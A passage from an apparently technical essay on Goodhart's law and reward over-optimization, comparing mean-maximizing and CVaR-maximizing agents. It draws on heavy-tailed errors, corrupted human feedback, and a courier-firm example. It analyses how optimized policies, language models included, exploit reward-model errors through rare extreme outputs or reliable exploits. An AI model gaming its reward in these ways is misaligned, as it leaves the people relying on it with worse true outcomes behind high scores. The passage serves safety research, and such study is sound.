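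Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar result without assuming that the proxy is a reordering. His proxy is a mixture, wV + (1 − w)S, where S is a spurious feature that the people giving feedback happened to reward. Each output's weight is then the product of exp(wV/β) and exp((1 − w)S/β). As β falls, the spurious factor can dominate the selection. In his example, training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

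### What CVaR changes in this model

*Chasing the Tail* considers only agents that maximize the mean, but we can extend its model to CVaR. The agent now maximizes the CVaR of U at level α, minus β times the KL divergence. Inserting the variational formula for CVaR turns this into a joint search for a policy and a threshold b that maximize

b − E[(b − U)⁺]/α − β · KL

For any fixed b, this is the earlier problem with a different score, −(b − U)⁺/α, in place of U. The weights therefore become

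exp(−(b − u)⁺/(αβ))

Every output that scores above b gets the same weight. Below b, the weight falls steeply, by a factor of e for each drop of αβ in the score.

To find the best threshold, we set the derivative with respect to b to zero. This gives a policy that puts exactly α of its probability below b. With uniform scores and a small β, the threshold is

b ≈ 1 − β(1 − α)

and the KL divergence is about ln(1/β) − α. At α = 1, the threshold is 1 and the weights are proportional to exp(u/β), so the result agrees with the one for the mean.

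With α = β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.91 and the KL divergence is again about 2.2 nats. The CVaR policy spreads 90% of its probability evenly over the outputs that score above 0.91 and puts the other 10% just below. No output becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the base policy, whereas a mean maximizer at the same KL divergence makes the highest-scoring outputs about 24 times as likely. If the proxy is accurate, the CVaR policy has a slightly lower expected true value than the mean maximizer (0.950 versus 0.959), but its worst tenth of outputs has a higher average (0.900 versus about 0.865).

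Because the weights are flat above b, ranking errors among outputs whose scores and true values are all above b make no difference. A reversal of the top 10% extends just below the threshold, so it does a little damage. It lowers the expected true value of the CVaR policy from 0.950 to 0.946, and that of the mean maximizer from 0.959 to 0.925. With this error, the CVaR policy has the higher expected true value, even though the mean maximizer was the agent maximizing expected value.

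The protection fades as optimization gets stronger. The table gives the expected true value with an accurate proxy and with one that reverses the top 10%. The CVaR policies have α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Each mean maximizer has the same KL divergence as the CVaR policy in its row.

| KL divergence | Mean maximizer, accurate proxy | Mean maximizer, top 10% reversed | CVaR maximizer, accurate proxy | CVaR maximizer, top 10% reversed |
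|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 nats | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 2.9 nats | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.975 | 0.925 |
| 4.5 nats | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.995 | 0.905 |

At β = 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.991, so almost all of the CVaR policy's outputs score in the top 1%. Under the reversed proxy, these outputs have true values just above 0.9. Full protection requires the flat region to be at least as wide as the misranked one. For a reversal of the top 10% at α = 0.1, this limits the KL divergence to about 2.1 nats. As β approaches zero, both agents converge to producing only the highest-scoring output, whose mean and CVaR are equal because its score is fixed.

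Much of the protection comes from spreading probability evenly across the top outputs. As α approaches zero, the CVaR policy becomes a random draw from the top β share of the base policy's outputs. This is quantilization, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends as a remedy for extremal Goodhart.

An even spread helps less when the proxy gives terrible outputs top scores. If the proxy swaps the best 1% of outputs with the worst 1%, the CVaR policy at 2.2 nats produces the terrible outputs 10% of the time, compared with about 22% for the mean maximizer. Its expected true value is also higher, at about 0.85 compared with 0.74. But the policy was meant to raise the average of its worst tenth of outputs, and it fails to do so. That average is 0.90 when outputs are ranked and scored by the proxy, but 0.005 when they are ranked and scored by true value.

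Errors at the bottom of the scale affect the CVaR policy even less than the mean maximizer, because the CVaR policy produces low-scoring outputs even more rarely. This result assumes that the policy can pick its outputs freely and that each output has a fixed score, so no bad outcome happens by chance. Many real problems don't meet these assumptions. At the courier firm, vans break down and scanner batteries die under every honest policy, so some low scores are unavoidable, and a CVaR maximizer has to compare policies by those scores.

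## Heavy-tailed error and why CVaR resists one form of it

The scores in *Chasing the Tail* run from 0 to 1, so errors can misrank outputs but cannot push any score above 1. If a proxy has no upper limit, one rare output can score high enough to dominate the average. Whether an agent can exploit this depends on the shape of the error's upper tail.

### Raising the mean with rare outputs

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores have a heavy upper tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high mean score while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small.

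The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a constant c and a high score t. Multiply the probability of every output that scores above t by the same factor, so that these outputs together have probability c/t, and scale the other probabilities down to make room. The high-scoring outputs average more than t, so they add more than c to the mean, however high t is. If Q(U > t) is the base policy's chance of scoring above t, the KL divergence is roughly

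(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / Q(U > t) )

With a heavy tail, ln(1/Q(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t², for t ≥ 1. Its mean score is then 2, and outputs above any such t average 2t. Raising the mean by 10 requires c to be about 5.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above t | KL divergence in nats |
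|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00007 |

At a threshold of 10,000, one output in 2,000 scores very high, at 20,000 on average, and the rest are almost exactly what the base policy would produce. Someone who read a few hundred outputs would probably notice nothing. By contrast, if the base policy's scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any light upper tail, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean.

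If the extreme scores come from the error X and the true value V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy has almost the same expected V. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning only that optimization leaves the true value no higher than under the base policy. This is much milder than the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which an agent undoes the benefits people have built up. But the true value can also fall if its own lower tail is heavy. Applying the same construction to −V gives policies arbitrarily close to the base policy with arbitrarily low expected V.

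The result carries over to language models. A model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore corresponds to some choice of token probabilities, including one that gives slightly more probability to texts with extreme scores.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the usual objective, E[U] − β · KL, has no maximum, and many policies achieve huge values. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence will grow without limit, in which case V might rise too. They worry more about the common practice of holding the KL divergence near a fixed target. Suppose an agent can adjust the quality of its outputs, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme those exploits are. Once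 the exploits account for most of the average score, the agent loses little by letting quality slip, and it can use the divergence this frees up to make the exploits more extreme.

### Light-tailed error that is independent of the true value

The result is much better if X and V are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected V of the best policy then rises without limit as β goes to zero, provided V has no upper bound.

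This is because the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If X and V are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the expected true value is the same as if the agent optimized V directly with the same β. For a standard normal V and β = 0.1, that value is 10. The error still increases the policy's divergence from the base. If X is also standard normal, the divergence is 100 nats, twice what it would be with a perfect proxy. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite for every β, so this best policy doesn't exist.

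Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler form of optimization, in which an agent picks at random among the outputs that score at least t. They assume that X and V are independent and that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws from a subexponential distribution is very large, it is almost always because one of the draws is very large. If the tail of V is also lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches the average E[V] as t rises. If the tail of X instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] rises without limit.

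For example, let V be standard normal and let X exceed x with probability 1/x². Selecting for X + V above 3 raises the expected V from 0 to about 0.84, but higher thresholds lower it again, to 0.47 at 5, 0.21 at 10 and 0.02 at 100. If X is instead normal with a standard deviation of 2, the expected V is about 2.1 at a threshold of 10 and keeps rising with the threshold.

### Weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law

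El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers changes as that group shrinks. In their weak version of Goodhart's law, the correlation disappears and further optimization is useless. In the strong version, it becomes negative and further optimization does harm.

An exponential error is on the boundary between light and heavy tails. Suppose the true value V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1. Once the required score is above 1, the expected true value stays at about 0.90 however high the requirement goes. With a power-law error, where the probability of an error larger than x falls as a power of x, the expected true value rises at first and then drops back towards 0.5, the average over all options.

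The drop occurs because a power-law error that has to be large is usually much larger than necessary. If the tail falls as 1/x², errors above x average 2x. To score at least 3, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 2. Such errors average 4, so its average score is 5. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 3. Such errors average 6, so its average score is 6. Among options that score at least 3, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

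Optimizing a proxy can become harmful early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal may become counterproductive for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the proxy stays useful under much stricter selection. In one of their examples, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the harm begins only around the top one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among the top scorers approaches one as selection becomes stricter, so the proxy gets better.

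Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies, because calculating the error's tail would require designers to write down the true objective, which they can't do. Maier and colleagues conclude that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimization. The uncertainty does justify a limit, but the claim about the default is less certain. They support it by arguing that the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a reason to expect large errors, but it doesn't establish how the error's tail compares with the true objective's.

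Designers can control the proxy's tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out their construction. But bounding the reward can create a new misspecification. For example, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A bound on the proxy does not bound the error either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that if the proxy has short tails and the true objective has a heavy lower tail, the error has a matching heavy upper tail, made up of disasters that the proxy misses. They suggest that the danger may then depend mostly on which tail of the true objective is heavier. They call this speculative because their theorems on relative tails require the error and the true objective to be independent, and in this case they are not.

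### When the error depends on the true value

If the error is independent of the true value V, selecting outputs with high proxy scores does not lower the average of V compared with choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. If the error is fixed at x, an output scores at least t exactly when its true value is at least t − x, and removing the outputs below that level cannot lower the average of V. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

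The theorem assumes that errors are independent of the true value, but real errors seldom are. At the courier firm, for example, scanning parcels at the depot produces both the largest errors and the lowest true values. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and they found that obvious ways to weaken the assumption make the theorem false.

Their counterexample uses an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. The true value, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An output can then score 10 either by being truly worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average, or by having a true value between −1 and 1 and an error of at least 9. The second is far more likely, so nearly all the top scorers have true values between −1 and 1.

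Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true value V as 0, but it is 1. As the threshold rises, the most likely way to reach it is a true value at the very top of the range where the error applies, plus a huge error. At a threshold of 10, the expected V is about 0.57. Even with the correct limit, making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best outputs makes the result of selection worse in this example, because the expected V would rise without limit if the same error applied at every true value. Excellent outputs would then get large positive errors as often as middling ones and could still be among the highest scorers.

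Dependence between the error and the true value can also make selection worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which the error averages zero at every true value but gets larger as the true value gets worse. The top scores then go mostly to terrible outputs whose large errors happened to be positive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can happen even if the error has the same variance at every true value. In their example, only the thickness of the error's tail changes, and the tail is thickest where the true value is worst. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity.

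These constructions show what is possible, but not what is typical. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more concrete example, a simulated recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever it has already shown them. The proxy underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest goal score was 56,539.

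Majka and El-Mhamdi work out how fast the goal falls in their case of a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is small. The goal is exponential with a mean of 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b − 1), where η is its smallest value and a larger b means a lighter tail. For large scores m,

E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b − 1)

With η = 10 and a score threshold of 100, the expected goal is about 0.01 if the error's tail falls as 1/x², and about 0.001 if it falls as 1/x³. The lighter-tailed error does more harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the results for independent errors.

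The comparison depends on holding the score fixed. An error of 100 is rarer under the lighter tail, and in this model rarer errors go with lower goal values. If we instead select the top 1% of outputs, the expected goal value is about 0.01 in both cases. The damage comes from the pairing of large errors with low goal values, which changing b does not affect, so the heaviness of the error's tail is not enough on its own to predict the outcome.

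Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the goal and the error are jointly normal, the goal keeps rising under optimization. This may be too optimistic for reward models. Kwa and colleagues measured some reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between the error and the true value explains the difference.

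### The cost of a high CVaR

The construction that raises the mean with only a small change to the policy has almost no effect on CVaR. In the example with a 1/t² tail, the base policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 1.03. Giving one output in 2,000 an average score of 20,000 raises the mean from 2 to 12 but leaves the CVaR at about 1.03. In the variational formula, every score above the threshold b counts as b, so CVaR limits the influence of high scores much as a bounded reward would. It still counts low scores in full, so a trading agent that maximized CVaR would still have reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

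We can work out the least that a high CVaR must cost. Suppose a policy has a CVaR of at least M. If a share α or more of its outputs scored below M, the worst α share would consist entirely of such outputs and would average less than M. So fewer than α of them score below M, and more than 1 − α score M or higher. Under the base policy, the probability of scoring that high is Q(U ≥ M). Sorting outputs into two groups, those that score at least M and those that don't, can't increase the KL divergence between the policies. The divergence between the grouped distributions is therefore a lower bound on the full divergence, and it gives

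KL ≥ (1 − α) · ln(1 / Q(U ≥ M)) − h(α)

where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α) is the binary entropy, which is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

The base policy scores at least 10 with probability 0.01, and h(0.1) is about 0.33. Reaching a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1 therefore requires a KL divergence from the base policy of at least 0.9 × 4.61 − 0.33, or about 3.8 nats. The bound is fairly tight, because a policy that keeps only outputs scoring above about 9.7 has a CVaR of 10 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. By contrast, raising the mean by 10 can require 0.005 nats or less.

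Reaching a CVaR of 100 takes at least 8.0 nats, and reaching 1,000 takes at least 12.1. An agent limited to 2.2 nats can't reach a CVaR above about 4.1, whatever it does with outputs in the extreme upper tail. The argument uses only the base policy's probability of reaching M, so it requires no assumption about the tail's shape or about independence.

The protection is weaker when α is larger. Reaching a CVaR of 10 requires a KL divergence from the base policy of at least 1.6 nats at α = 0.5, but only 0.14 nats at α = 0.9. For any α below 1, the required divergence still grows without limit as M rises, provided high scores are increasingly rare under the base policy. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, which can rise indefinitely with vanishing divergence.

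Changing the penalty is another way to stop a model from raising expected reward with almost no KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each output has become more likely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average factor, so a few outputs with enormous factors count for much more. In the example with the 1/t² tail, moving a share 5/t of probability above t has a Rényi divergence of about 3.3 nats at every high threshold, while its KL divergence goes to zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in expected reward finite for heavy-tailed rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition excludes power laws, such as the 1/t² tail.

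Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. To give the reward a heavy tail, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. A stronger reward model that took no part in training judged the results. As the policy moved away from the base model, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and then levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Transforming the rewards didn't change how they ranked outputs, so misranked outputs alone can't explain why the transformed rewards did more harm. But the researchers held the penalty's coefficient fixed, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at these orders, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty overall rather than from its treatment of the tail.

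### Heavy tails at the bottom

An agent cannot exploit a heavy lower tail of error in the same way. It can make a one-in-a-million output thousands of times more likely, but it can only lower a probability to zero. Avoiding false alarms therefore raises the mean score by at most the amount they were lowering it, which is finite if the mean score is finite.

Suppose every output has a true value of 0 and the proxy scores 99% of them correctly. The other 1% are false alarms that score −200 on average, and the chance that a false alarm scores below −x is (100/x)², for x of 100 or more. The base policy's mean score is −2. A policy that avoids all the false alarms raises the mean to 0 with a KL divergence from the base policy of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, but the gain can never be more than 2.

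CVaR multiplies the gain by up to 1/α. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outputs consists of the false alarms and nine times as many zeros, so the CVaR is −20 and avoiding the false alarms raises it by 20. At α = 0.01, the gain is 200. At α = 0.001, only the worst tenth of the false alarms counts, and the gain is about 632. Because the tail is heavy, the gain keeps growing as α shrinks, although it is finite for every positive α. A CVaR maximizer would thus accept a much larger loss elsewhere to avoid these mistaken scores than an expected-value maximizer would, even though avoiding them adds no true value.

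Missed disasters, by contrast, get ordinary proxy scores. An agent has no special reason to seek them out, but neither the mean of U nor its CVaR gives it a reason to avoid them. If the true objective has a heavy lower tail that the proxy does not capture, lowering α will not correct the error.

### Large budgets and reliable high scores

An agent can still reach a high CVaR if it is allowed enough KL divergence to meet the lower bound. A few nats is not much for ordinary optimization, since the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues went as far as 10 nats.

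When the proxy is heavy-tailed, a KL penalty without a hard limit on KL divergence doesn't stop a CVaR maximizer from pushing the proxy score up indefinitely. A policy that keeps only the outputs scoring above t has a CVaR of at least t at every α. If the probability of scoring above t falls as 1/t², the policy's KL divergence is 2 ln t. At β = 1, raising t to 100 adds about 100 points of CVaR for a penalty of 9.2. Raising t further still increases the objective, because t grows faster than any multiple of ln t. The same is true of heavy tails in general, so the penalized CVaR objective has no maximum either.

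This policy is also the random selection above a threshold that Kwa and colleagues analysed, so their result applies to its true value. In the earlier example with a normal V and an independent power-law error, selecting above 3 gives a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats and an expected V of 0.84. Selecting above 10 gives 4.6 nats and an expected V of 0.21, and selecting above 100 gives 9.2 nats and 0.02. A modest limit on the KL divergence preserves most of the benefit, while an agent without a limit ends up no better than the base policy, as an expected-value maximizer can.

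The bound also offers little protection against a reliable exploit that the base policy already produces fairly often. If one base output in 20 is such an exploit, a policy that always produces it can have a KL divergence from the base policy of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and its CVaR equals the exploit's full score at every α.

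## The view that risk aversion magnifies errors in the lower tail

CVaR limits the influence of rare high scores, but it multiplies the weight of the worst outcomes by up to 1/α, including any mistakes in their scores. A risk-averse agent therefore relies most on the proxy's scores for the outcomes where mistakes do the most harm. The designer may also have little data about these outcomes, since disasters are rare.

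### How far errors can move CVaR

The dual formula limits the effect of the proxy's errors. Let q be the weights that produce the CVaR of V. The CVaR of U is the lowest mean that any permitted weights can produce, so it is no higher than the mean that q produces:

CVaR(U) ≤ E[qU] = E[qV] + E[qX] = CVaR(V) + E[qX]

No weight exceeds 1/α, so E[qX] is at most E|X|/α. Exchanging U and V gives the same limit in the other direction, and therefore

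|CVaR(U) − CVaR(V)| ≤ E|X| / α

*Beyond Expected Profit* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) proves this inequality from the variational formula. If a score is off by x, its shortfall below any threshold changes by at most |x|, and the formula divides the expected shortfall by α.

Another limit uses the root-mean-square error, √E[X²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[qX] is at most √E[q²] · √E[X²]. The weights average one and never exceed 1/α, so E[q²] is at most 1/α, and

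|CVaR(U) − CVaR(V)| ≤ √E[X²] / √α

At α = 0.05, this limit is about 4.5 times the root-mean-square error, while the first limit is 20 times the mean absolute error. Either limit can be tighter, because the root-mean-square error is usually larger than the mean absolute error.

Suppose the proxy scores 1% of outcomes 10 points too low, all of them among the worst 5%, and scores everything else correctly. The proxy's mean is then 0.1 too low, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2 too low. This CVaR error equals the first limit and is below the second, which is 4.5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a similar case, a loss that is zero except for one rare large value, to show that its own worst-case bound is tight.

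Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 have the same root-mean-square size as the errors in this example, but they affect every outcome a little. The first limit then allows a change of 16 and the second still allows 4.5, but the largest change these errors can cause is 2.06, the average of the largest 5% of them.

Shapiro and Li (2026) point out in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that even a tiny share of erroneous scores can move CVaR by any amount if the errors can be any size. The mean has the same weakness, but risk aversion can make it 1/α times worse for low scores. Value-at-risk, the cutoff for the worst α share, barely moves when the share of errors is small, but it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. Some writers therefore count CVaR's sensitivity to large losses as an advantage. An agent that has only the score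 can't tell a large loss from an erroneously low score, so it responds to both.

### False alarms and missed disasters

The direction of an error matters as well as its location. Let V be standard normal, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is −2.06, and suppose the proxy is off by 10 on 1% of outcomes.

| Error | Change in the mean | Change in CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 too low, on the truly worst 1% | −0.1 | −2.00 |
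| 10 too low, on a random 1% | −0.1 | −1.66 |
| 10 too high, on the truly worst 1% | +0.1 | +0.21 |
| 10 too high, on a random 1% | +0.1 | +0.004 |

False alarms are concentrated in the proxy's lower tail even when they occur at random, because any outcome with a very low score falls there, whatever its true value. If the proxy scores a disaster above the tail's cutoff, the outcome with the next-lowest score replaces it in the average. The disaster's true value could then be −20 or −2,000 without changing the proxy's CVaR.

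At the courier firm, a CVaR maximizer can sacrifice far too much value to avoid false alarms. Suppose 95% of deliveries are punctual and worth 8, and 5% are late and worth 2. On 1% of all deliveries, the scanner's battery dies at the door and a punctual parcel gets a recorded score of −20. Drivers could prevent this by recharging the scanner before every delivery, but the delay would take 3 points off each one.

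An expected-value maximizer would reject the recharging policy because it lowers the mean score from 7.42 to 4.70, but a CVaR maximizer with α = 0.05 would adopt it because it raises the CVaR of the score from −2.4 to −1. Adopting it would lower the true mean from 7.7 to 4.7 and the true CVaR from 2 to −1. The same happens at any α below about 0.09.

False alarms can also hide real differences between policies. At α = 0.01, the dead batteries make up all of the worst 1%, so a policy that made half the parcels late would have the same CVaR, −20, as one that made 5% late. An error that lowers every policy's mean by the same amount wouldn't change an expected-value maximizer's choice, but it can leave a CVaR maximizer with no reason to prefer the better policy.

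Now suppose the batteries are reliable but drivers crush 1% of all parcels. The crushed parcels arrive on time, so they score 8, but their true value is −20. Better padding would prevent this damage but take 0.1 points off every delivery. It would raise the true mean from 7.42 to 7.60 and the true CVaR at α = 0.05 from −2.4 to 1.9. But it would lower every proxy score by 0.1, so both kinds of agent would refuse it, whatever the value of α.

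Mislabelled training data has a similar effect to false alarms, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a serious mistake. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers trained to minimize their average loss with classifiers trained on CVaR, the average loss on the worst α share of training examples. On a set of about 5,000 criminal records, CVaR training was very unstable and less accurate than average-loss training. It became accurate and stable after they removed the 1,000 examples hardest to fit. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the change harmed average-loss training slightly and CVaR training badly.

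CVaR training can still be worthwhile when the data contain mistakes. On a large set of face photographs, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Discarding a small share of the highest-loss examples before calculating CVaR raised the worst group's accuracy further, to 72.2%. However, the highest-loss examples aren't always mistakes, and discarding too many lowered the worst group's accuracy again. Similarly, an agent that ignored its lowest scores would ignore some real disasters along with the errors.

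Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, propose a method that corrects for contaminated training data and, as a separate step in the model, protects against changes in conditions after training. They avoid CVaR-type objectives for this because such objectives can amplify outliers.

### Learning from corrupted human comparisons

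Ni and Lai study how mistaken human feedback affects an agent learning to maximize CVaR. In each of K episodes, the agent acts, and a person then compares the resulting trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) with a fixed reference trajectory. An adversary sees the person's answer and may reverse it, up to C times in all. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the agent has to infer the weights from the answers. Its regret is the total amount by which the true CVaR of its policies falls short of the best achievable.

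Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible reward functions and picks the policy with the highest CVaR under the most favourable of them. It gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood combinations of features, because a reversed answer could do the most damage there. When the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, the regret is at most of order

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

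ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here κ is the smallest rate at which a difference in reward changes the probability that the person prefers one trajectory. If κ is small, each comparison reveals little.

The first term arises because the agent learns from honest but noisy answers. The proof weights the agent's uncertainty about each trajectory by that trajectory's CVaR weight. These weights average one and are never larger than 1/α, so their average square is also at most 1/α. Summing the uncertainty over many episodes with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a factor of 1/√α, as in the root-mean-square limit above.

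Reversed answers may not cancel out in this way, and the adversary can choose which ones to reverse. The proof therefore allows for their effect to fall on trajectories with the full weight of 1/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the statistical term by about 4.5 and the corruption term by 20. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the corruption term becomes the larger one once C exceeds √(αK). With K = 6,000 episodes, this threshold is about 77 reversed answers at α = 1 and 17 at α = 0.05.

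This is an upper bound for one algorithm, and another might do better. Other work supports the statistical term. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that regret of order √(K/α) is unavoidable for CVaR learning even without corruption, when the agent observes numerical rewards. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, shows that an existing algorithm achieves this rate for any distribution of bounded returns, given enough episodes.

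The known lower bound for the corruption term comes from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which proves that regret of order dC is unavoidable for average reward in a related problem with corrupted numerical rewards. This matches the term's dependence on d and C at α = 1, but it doesn't establish whether the extra factor of 1/α is necessary.

Ni and Lai tested their algorithm in a small simulated environment with nine policies and four final outcomes. They compared it with a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. They used four attacks that reversed answers: one at random, one greedily, one with knowledge of the true reward, and one to steer the agent towards a chosen wrong target. They did ten runs under each attack, with 6,000 episodes, 20 reversed answers and α = 0.2.

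| Agent's knowledge of the environment | Mean final regret, weighted comparisons | Mean final regret, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Learned during the experiment | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

The ranges cover the four attacks. With a known environment, weighting roughly halved the regret and did better in all ten runs under every attack. But in a second set of experiments, which varied the number of reversed answers, a simpler learner that assumed all answers were honest sometimes had even lower regret, because it treated fewer reward functions as plausible and so explored less. However, with a known environment and 80 reversed answers, its set of plausible reward functions excluded the true one at some point in every one of the ten runs. These results support the weighting method, but they can't confirm the 1/α factor, because α was 0.2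 throughout.

Ni and Lai apply CVaR once, to the total reward of a trajectory. Some algorithms apply it at every step, which compounds the weights. The regret analysis in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) contains a factor of 1/α^(H − 1) under a square root, where H is the number of steps. With α = 0.2 and five steps, the square root of this factor is 25.

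### When the worst case applies

The factor of 1/α is a worst case, and ordinary noise has a much smaller effect. In the earlier example of a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and independent normal noise, the noise changed the CVaR at α = 0.05 by 0.23, while the two limits allowed changes of 7.7 and 2.2. Errors have to be concentrated in the lower tail to have a much larger effect. This is a good reply where errors are small or mostly upward, but a weaker one where the proxy makes large false alarms, because these put an outcome in the lower tail whatever its true value.

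A false alarm also does much less harm if the agent can avoid it without losing much. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives terrible scores to 1% of a language model's good replies. The language model can give other good replies, so the user loses almost nothing. As in the extension of *Chasing the Tail*, a CVaR policy that can choose its outputs freely rarely produces low-scoring ones, so errors in the scores of those outputs hardly affect it.

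The courier firm doesn't have this freedom, because a battery can die on any honest delivery. So the same proxy error can be nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on whether the low score results from the agent's own choice or from chance.

In language-model training, whether the model can learn to avoid the bad outcomes depends on where the developer applies CVaR. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that lets users choose α at inference time. For each prompt, the method calculates the CVaR of the learned reward, minus a KL penalty, over the model's possible replies. It then averages these values over prompts. The bad outcomes within each calculation come from the model's random choice of reply, so the model can learn to avoid them.

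A developer could instead calculate one CVaR over all prompts and replies. Suppose the reward model gives very low scores to every reply to questions about drug doses, even correct replies. The language model has no control over its prompts, so these questions would fill the worst share of outcomes whatever it replied. Training would then concentrate on small differences between mistaken scores and could neglect real failures on other questions.

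## The view that an optimized risk measure is itself gamed

An agent that maximizes CVaR can choose a policy with a poor CVaR even if the designer has defined the proxy correctly and every recorded score is accurate. The agent has to estimate each policy's CVaR from a limited record of outcomes, and the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. On this view, shifting the emphasis from one tail to the other doesn't protect the agent, because the optimizer's curse applies to whatever quantity the agent maximizes.

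Suppose the courier firm compares one careful delivery plan with 50 hurried ones. Every careful delivery scores 7. Each hurried plan loses 3% of its parcels, which score −20, and its other deliveries score 8. The scores are accurate, so U = V. At α = 0.05, the careful plan has a CVaR of 7 and each hurried plan has a CVaR of −8.8. The firm doesn't know this, so it tries each plan on 100 deliveries. A hurried plan has about a 5% chance of losing nothing in its trial, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 91%. That plan has a CVaR of 8 in its trial, so the firm adopts it. With 300 trial deliveries per plan, the chance of this mistake falls to about 0.5%.

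When a trial of a hurried plan happens to include no bad outcomes, it overstates the plan's mean by 0.84 and its CVaR by 16.8. Tail errors therefore still matter when CVaR is the objective, because searching by CVaR favours policies whose worst outcomes are scored too high or missing from the record. A few lucky high scores do little to raise a policy's CVaR.

CVaR is also harder to estimate than the mean. With n recorded outcomes, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

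√Var[(b − U)⁺] / (α√n)

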